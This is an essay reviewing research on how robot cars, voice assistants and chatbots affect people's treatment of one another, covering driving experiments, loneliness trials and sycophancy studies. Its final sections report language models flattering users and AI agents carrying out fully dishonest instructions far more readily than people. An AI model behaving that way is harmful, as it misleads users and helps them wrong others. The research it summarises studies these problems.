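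The newer research on children has mostly looked at how they treat the devices, rather than whether that changes how they treat people. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave eight children aged six to eleven three toys that ran on language models. The children were curious and treated the toys as social beings, but began to test and provoke them when the toys misunderstood them or behaved oddly. Dangol and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children mistreated a humanoid robot in public, often to see how it would respond. Some of what parents hear as rudeness may therefore be experimentation, which a child has less reason to try on a friend whose reactions she already knows. Strathmann, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *Alexa, shut up!*, studied negative talk to voice assistants in family homes over two and a half years. That is long enough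 for a habit to form, but they studied how people speak to the device, not to each other.

Sherry Turkle's separate warning about empathy concerns displacement, the loss of contact with people because a machine has taken their place. An experiment with one made-up word or a survey of students' politeness can't test that warning.

### Driving as a social skill

Christakis's three predictions about driverless cars need different evidence. The first was that people might gradually lose their cooperation skills once they no longer drive. The second was that drivers lulled by a steady autonomous car would have more accidents once they reached a stretch of road with only human drivers. The third was that driving beside cars that obey every traffic law would make people drive better.

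The first prediction is that people will get worse at cooperating through lack of practice, while the second and third are that habits learned with machines will carry over to people. The first is the least convincing, because driving is one of many occasions for cooperation. Plenty of people never drive, and Christakis gave no reason to think that they are worse at taking turns.

His later work on driving focused on courtesy. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, used the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road and at least one must swerve to avoid a crash. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and a driver who swerves loses 4 of them. If both drivers go straight, they crash and get nothing. If one swerves, she gets 6 and the other gets 10.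 If both swerve, each gets 6. Two drivers who meet repeatedly do best by taking turns swerving, which gives each an average of 8.

Now suppose that each car swerves by itself at the last moment, which lowers its driver's payoff by 3. A driver who goes straight gets 7 if the other also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves. A driver who swerves by hand gets 6 either way. Neither driver has an immediate reason to give way, although both would do better by taking turns.

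In the experiment, 300 people in 150 pairs drove small robot cars around a model landscape through their web browsers. Each pair played ten rounds. A player could earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the goal quickly, but earned nothing if they crashed or took more than 30 seconds. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent. Some cars braked automatically, some steered automatically, some did both and some did neither. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" There were 15 pairs in each condition. The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns to give way.

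| Type of car | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Turn-taking was rare among manual drivers until they could communicate, and it never appeared with automatic steering. Speed seems to be the reason, because giving way only works if the other driver has time to notice and go through. Players with automatic steering drove fast and left the swerving to the car. They also sent fewer messages, and often passed each other before a message could arrive. Automatic braking slowed the cars down, which gave people time to respond to each other. Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one player gave way to the other from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent.

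Christakis's column misdescribed half of the result. He wrote that simple aids "such as auto-steering or auto-braking" eroded reciprocity on the road, but in the experiment automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Shirado and colleagues themselves distinguished automatic braking, which left the decision to the driver, from automatic steering, which took it away.

Automatic steering also significantly reduced crashes, though a few players still hit each other from the side. Manual drivers who couldn't send messages crashed in 10.7 per cent of rounds. Among pairs who could send messages, automatic steering raised average earnings from 55.8 to 65.4 cents a round. Players with automatic steering also earned more than the manual drivers who successfully took turns, so swerving automatically was more profitable in practice than in the example above. It seems harsh to call people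 selfish for not taking turns when the car makes a crash less likely and both players arrive sooner.

The results for cars with both systems are better evidence that something social was lost. These cars stopped, slowed down and then swerved, which took longer than swerving by hand, so players again had a financial reason to take turns. They took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once people know they can't collide head-on, they stop seeing the other driver as someone they have to solve a problem with.

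### What happened when the assistance stopped

To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers had another 15 pairs drive five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. After losing the automatic steering, the players did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected had it stayed on (p = 0.826). Their driving and messaging did not change significantly either. A further 15 pairs, who got automatic steering only halfway through, adapted to it quickly.

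This is the closest the driving research comes to showing carry-over, since people continued to behave as if they had automatic steering after they had lost it. The researchers found no sign that players in the main experiment changed their behaviour progressively with practice, which is evidence against explaining the result by inexperience with manual driving. The sample is a more serious problem, because with 15 pairs and five rounds, a failure to find a recovery is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The players also kept the same partner throughout, so each had just watched the other drive straight ahead five times and had good reason to expect them to do it again. To show that automatic steering had changed how players treat people in general, the researchers would have to give them new partners, as Harrell and Traeger did.

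In his column, Christakis said the consequence was more frequent crashes when people drove without assistance. The published argument for a lasting effect is based on giving way, driving style and messages, so his claim about crashes goes beyond it.

In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared 120 pairs, half driving robot cars and half driving virtual ones. Again, nobody with automatic steering took turns, whether the cars were real or virtual and whether or not players could communicate. Much the same team used the same game, and the figures for manual robot cars are almost identical to those from 2023, so the study is best read as an extension of the earlier work rather than independent confirmation.

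The new results concern the virtual cars. Without automatic steering, players crashed them in about 19 to 23 per cent of rounds, compared with about 11 per cent for robot cars. Messages raised turn-taking from 4.7 to 24.7 per cent with robot cars, but only from 15.3 to 17.3 per cent with virtual ones. People seem to take both the danger and the other driver more seriously when the cars are physical, even if they are palm-sized. A simulator study of courtesy could therefore miss effects that would appear on a road, or find effects that would not.

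In both experiments, the two players in a pair always had the same kind of car and knew it. So neither experiment included the person Christakis worried about in 2019, an ordinary driver who meets someone else's autonomous car and then drives on among humans. *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) came closer, using online surveys to ask how drivers would respond to autonomous and human-driven cars in similar dilemmas. But a survey can't show how attentively people drive after meeting an autonomous car.

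### Driverless cars on real roads

Driverless cars are now common enough in some American cities to test the predictions about attention. In an analysis of many millions of driverless miles, the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars and supports the essay's remark that autonomous vehicles could prevent accidents.

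The analysis doesn't settle the question of spillovers, because it counts against Waymo only crashes that involve its cars. Suppose a driver follows a Waymo car for ten minutes, relaxes, turns onto another street and hits a cyclist. If that crash entered the figures at all, it would be part of the human record, which would make Waymo's cars look better by comparison. Similarly, if driving near Waymo's cars made people more careful, the crashes they avoided elsewhere would not appear as a benefit of the cars.

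Christakis's example was also set on a highway, with an autonomous car holding a steady speed. Waymo operates mainly on city streets, where constant stops and turns make human drivers harder to lull. To look for a spillover there, researchers could count crashes that involve only human drivers before and after driverless cars arrive in a district, and compare the change with that in similar districts without driverless cars. They would also need to follow individual drivers to tell whether any change came from habits learned beside the cars or from a different mix of traffic.

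## Chatbots as confidants and helpers

Christakis cited the writer Judith Shulevitz, who had said in The Atlantic that she confessed things to Google Assistant that she wouldn't tell her husband. He asked what would happen to marriages and friendships if people grew more comfortable talking intimately to devices. He also saw a problem with companies designing devices to make people feel better, which may not help them face painful truths. He feared that relationships could become "less reciprocal, or shallower, or more narcissistic".

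If Shulevitz tells the device something instead of telling her husband, the device has displaced him. Even if she still talks to him, a machine may change how she treats him by first assuring her that she is right.

More than a quarter of American adults, including nearly 40 per cent of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study cited in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026). But personal talk is a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages.

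These figures are compatible, because someone can ask for fifty recipes and only once for advice about a marriage. The 1.9 per cent may also undercount confiding, since the largest category, "practical guidance", can include requests for advice. It excludes companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which many people use for company.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on displacement comes from an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran between May and July 2026. They studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

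Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This is a small change. Among 100 people ranked by loneliness, it would move someone in the middle about four places toward the less lonely end. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support (by 0.10 standard deviations) and more frequent contact with people in person (by 0.18). They did not work significantly less, and neither their mood nor their general well-being changed significantly.

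Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the longer break also increased the time people spent socialising. The difference in time grew steadily over the fortnight, but its average was not significant (p = 0.077). The difference in the number of people they talked to each day also grew steadily, and its average was significant.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. It also reported using AI less, though usage records from some participants showed no significant difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that the benefit would last if people fully returned to their old habits.

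The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness. Those who lasted the fourteen days also earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. The money probably doesn't explain the result, because it should also have improved people's mood, which didn't change. The bonus may explain why 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the other, but the estimates were similar when the researchers adjusted for the difference. OpenAI helped to pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the study and no obvious reason to want this result.

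Few people in the experiment used ChatGPT mainly as Shulevitz used Google Assistant. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Christakis expected machines to compete with people for intimacy, but these results suggest that they also compete with people as a source of help. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of her mother for a recipe usually misses out on some conversation.

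The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7 per cent of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, 9.2 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3 per cent reported little or no change. The experiment also removed every use of AI at once, so it can't show that the practical uses were responsible. However, the break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. This fits the explanation, since long-standing users had perhaps got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

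If people are asking each other for less help, this is a social spillover that the essay missed. A mother whose child no longer phones her for help loses some company, even if she has never used a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only users, so they can't say how large that loss is. Asking for less help would also make relationships less reciprocal, since people who ask for favours usually expect to return them. *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (Keeler and Murphy, 2026) raises a related concern, that chatbots may provide some of the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one.

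### Chatbots as company

Research on people who use chatbots for company is more mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) proposed that companion chatbots help because users feel heard. Their experiments found temporary relief from loneliness, including in a week-long study. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in these experiments a companion chatbot helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

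This is a real benefit, but Christakis was asking about spouses and friends, who ought to be better company than a stranger. Even the comparison with strangers may depend on how long the study lasts. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, worked on an experiment that randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. That study measured loneliness over time, and a short experiment would miss any effect of a stranger becoming a friend, as may happen over a longer period.

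*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. But only 155 people finished, and a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, roughly five times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score significantly better on a separate scale of social health. Users may therefore be poor judges of how a chatbot affects their social lives.

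OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

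People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness and socialising. This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. The randomly assigned topics are more relevant to Christakis's discussion of chatbots as confidants. People told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, after adjustment for time spent. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The difference in loneliness faded among people who talked for longer, whereas one would expect it to grow if confiding itself made people lonely.

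Dunn and Dunnigan Folk instead studied people's ordinary chatbot use, surveying about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. In results published in 2026, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. Their sense of social connection, a more stable measure, did not significantly decline. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows which change came first, but something else, such as a slowly failing marriage, could still have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

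In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But all three were measured at the same time, so a lack of company may have led people to chatbots, rather than the other way round.

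These findings conflict less than they seem to. An evening with a chatbot can be less lonely than an evening alone, even if a year of such evenings leaves someone with fewer friends. The trials mostly added a few minutes of conversation a day, often for people new to companion chatbots, and those minutes probably replaced something less valuable than time with a friend. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it regularly, which is a better way to find out what it has replaced. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food.

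A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. In another experiment from Dunn's group, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

### Machines that take the user's side

Christakis was right to expect that machines would tell people what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with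 the poster 51 per cent of the time.

To find out whether this affects how people treat each other, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10 per cent. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

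This is close to what Christakis feared, because a conversation with a machine changed how people meant to treat someone who took no part in it. However, the comparison chatbot disapproved, and its criticism may explain some of the difference by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and add that people often took neutral answers as approval.

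*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare flattering AI with a neutral chatbot, and found weaker effects. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with somebody else. A single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, so this result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests Cheng and colleagues' figures may overstate the effect of flattery alone.

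Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Those assigned to an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, but spent no less time with others. They did not become significantly less humble about their opinions or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. The trial therefore offers some support for Christakis's fear that AI could make relationships shallower, but not much for his fear that it could make them "more narcissistic".

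Another of their experiments resembles Shulevitz's situation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name the friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about a problem, then had them discuss the problem with an AI. People who got the flattering AI expected to work harder to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Someone who feels that way has less reason to tell her husband, though the differences were small and the researchers didn't check whether the later conversation took place.

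Flattery from a person would probably do similar harm. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the flattering reply, its effect on their judgement and willingness to make amends did not change significantly. So the case against chatbots depends partly on whether they flatter more than the people they replace. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real life.

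This is a good objection to the Reddit comparison in particular. The human approval rate on those posts was zero because Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts that the forum condemned. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel might easily take that side. Cheng and colleagues replied that judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results, and that it was still an open question whether people closer to the user would agree with the user more. Meng's objection does not affect the experiments on apologising, which compared one AI reply with another.

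The problem will be hard to solve by leaving it to users. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best. Warnings don't seem to help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 people, some of whom saw a banner warning them about sycophancy before they discussed a dispute with a chatbot. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

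### Machines that cheat on request

The dice experiments that Christakis cited in 2023 concern a machine that helps its user to be dishonest. The largest single rise in his figures, from 50 to 88 per cent, came when people could delegate to an AI agent that could decide to cheat for them. Being able to have another person lie for them had also made almost as much difference.

The team published the work in Nature two years later as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, helps to explain the jump to 88 per cent. People asked for more cheating when they could do so without spelling it out, either by choosing examples for the machine to learn from or by giving it a broad goal. Telling a machine to earn as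 much as possible is presumably easier than telling it to report a six whatever the dice show. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it can't be due only to dishonest people preferring to use a machine.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and machines responded to dishonest instructions, and this result is closer to Christakis's thesis than the one he cited. The machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A person asked to lie may refuse or look uncomfortable, and some people won't ask because they expect that reaction. Someone who uses a machine avoids this check. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.
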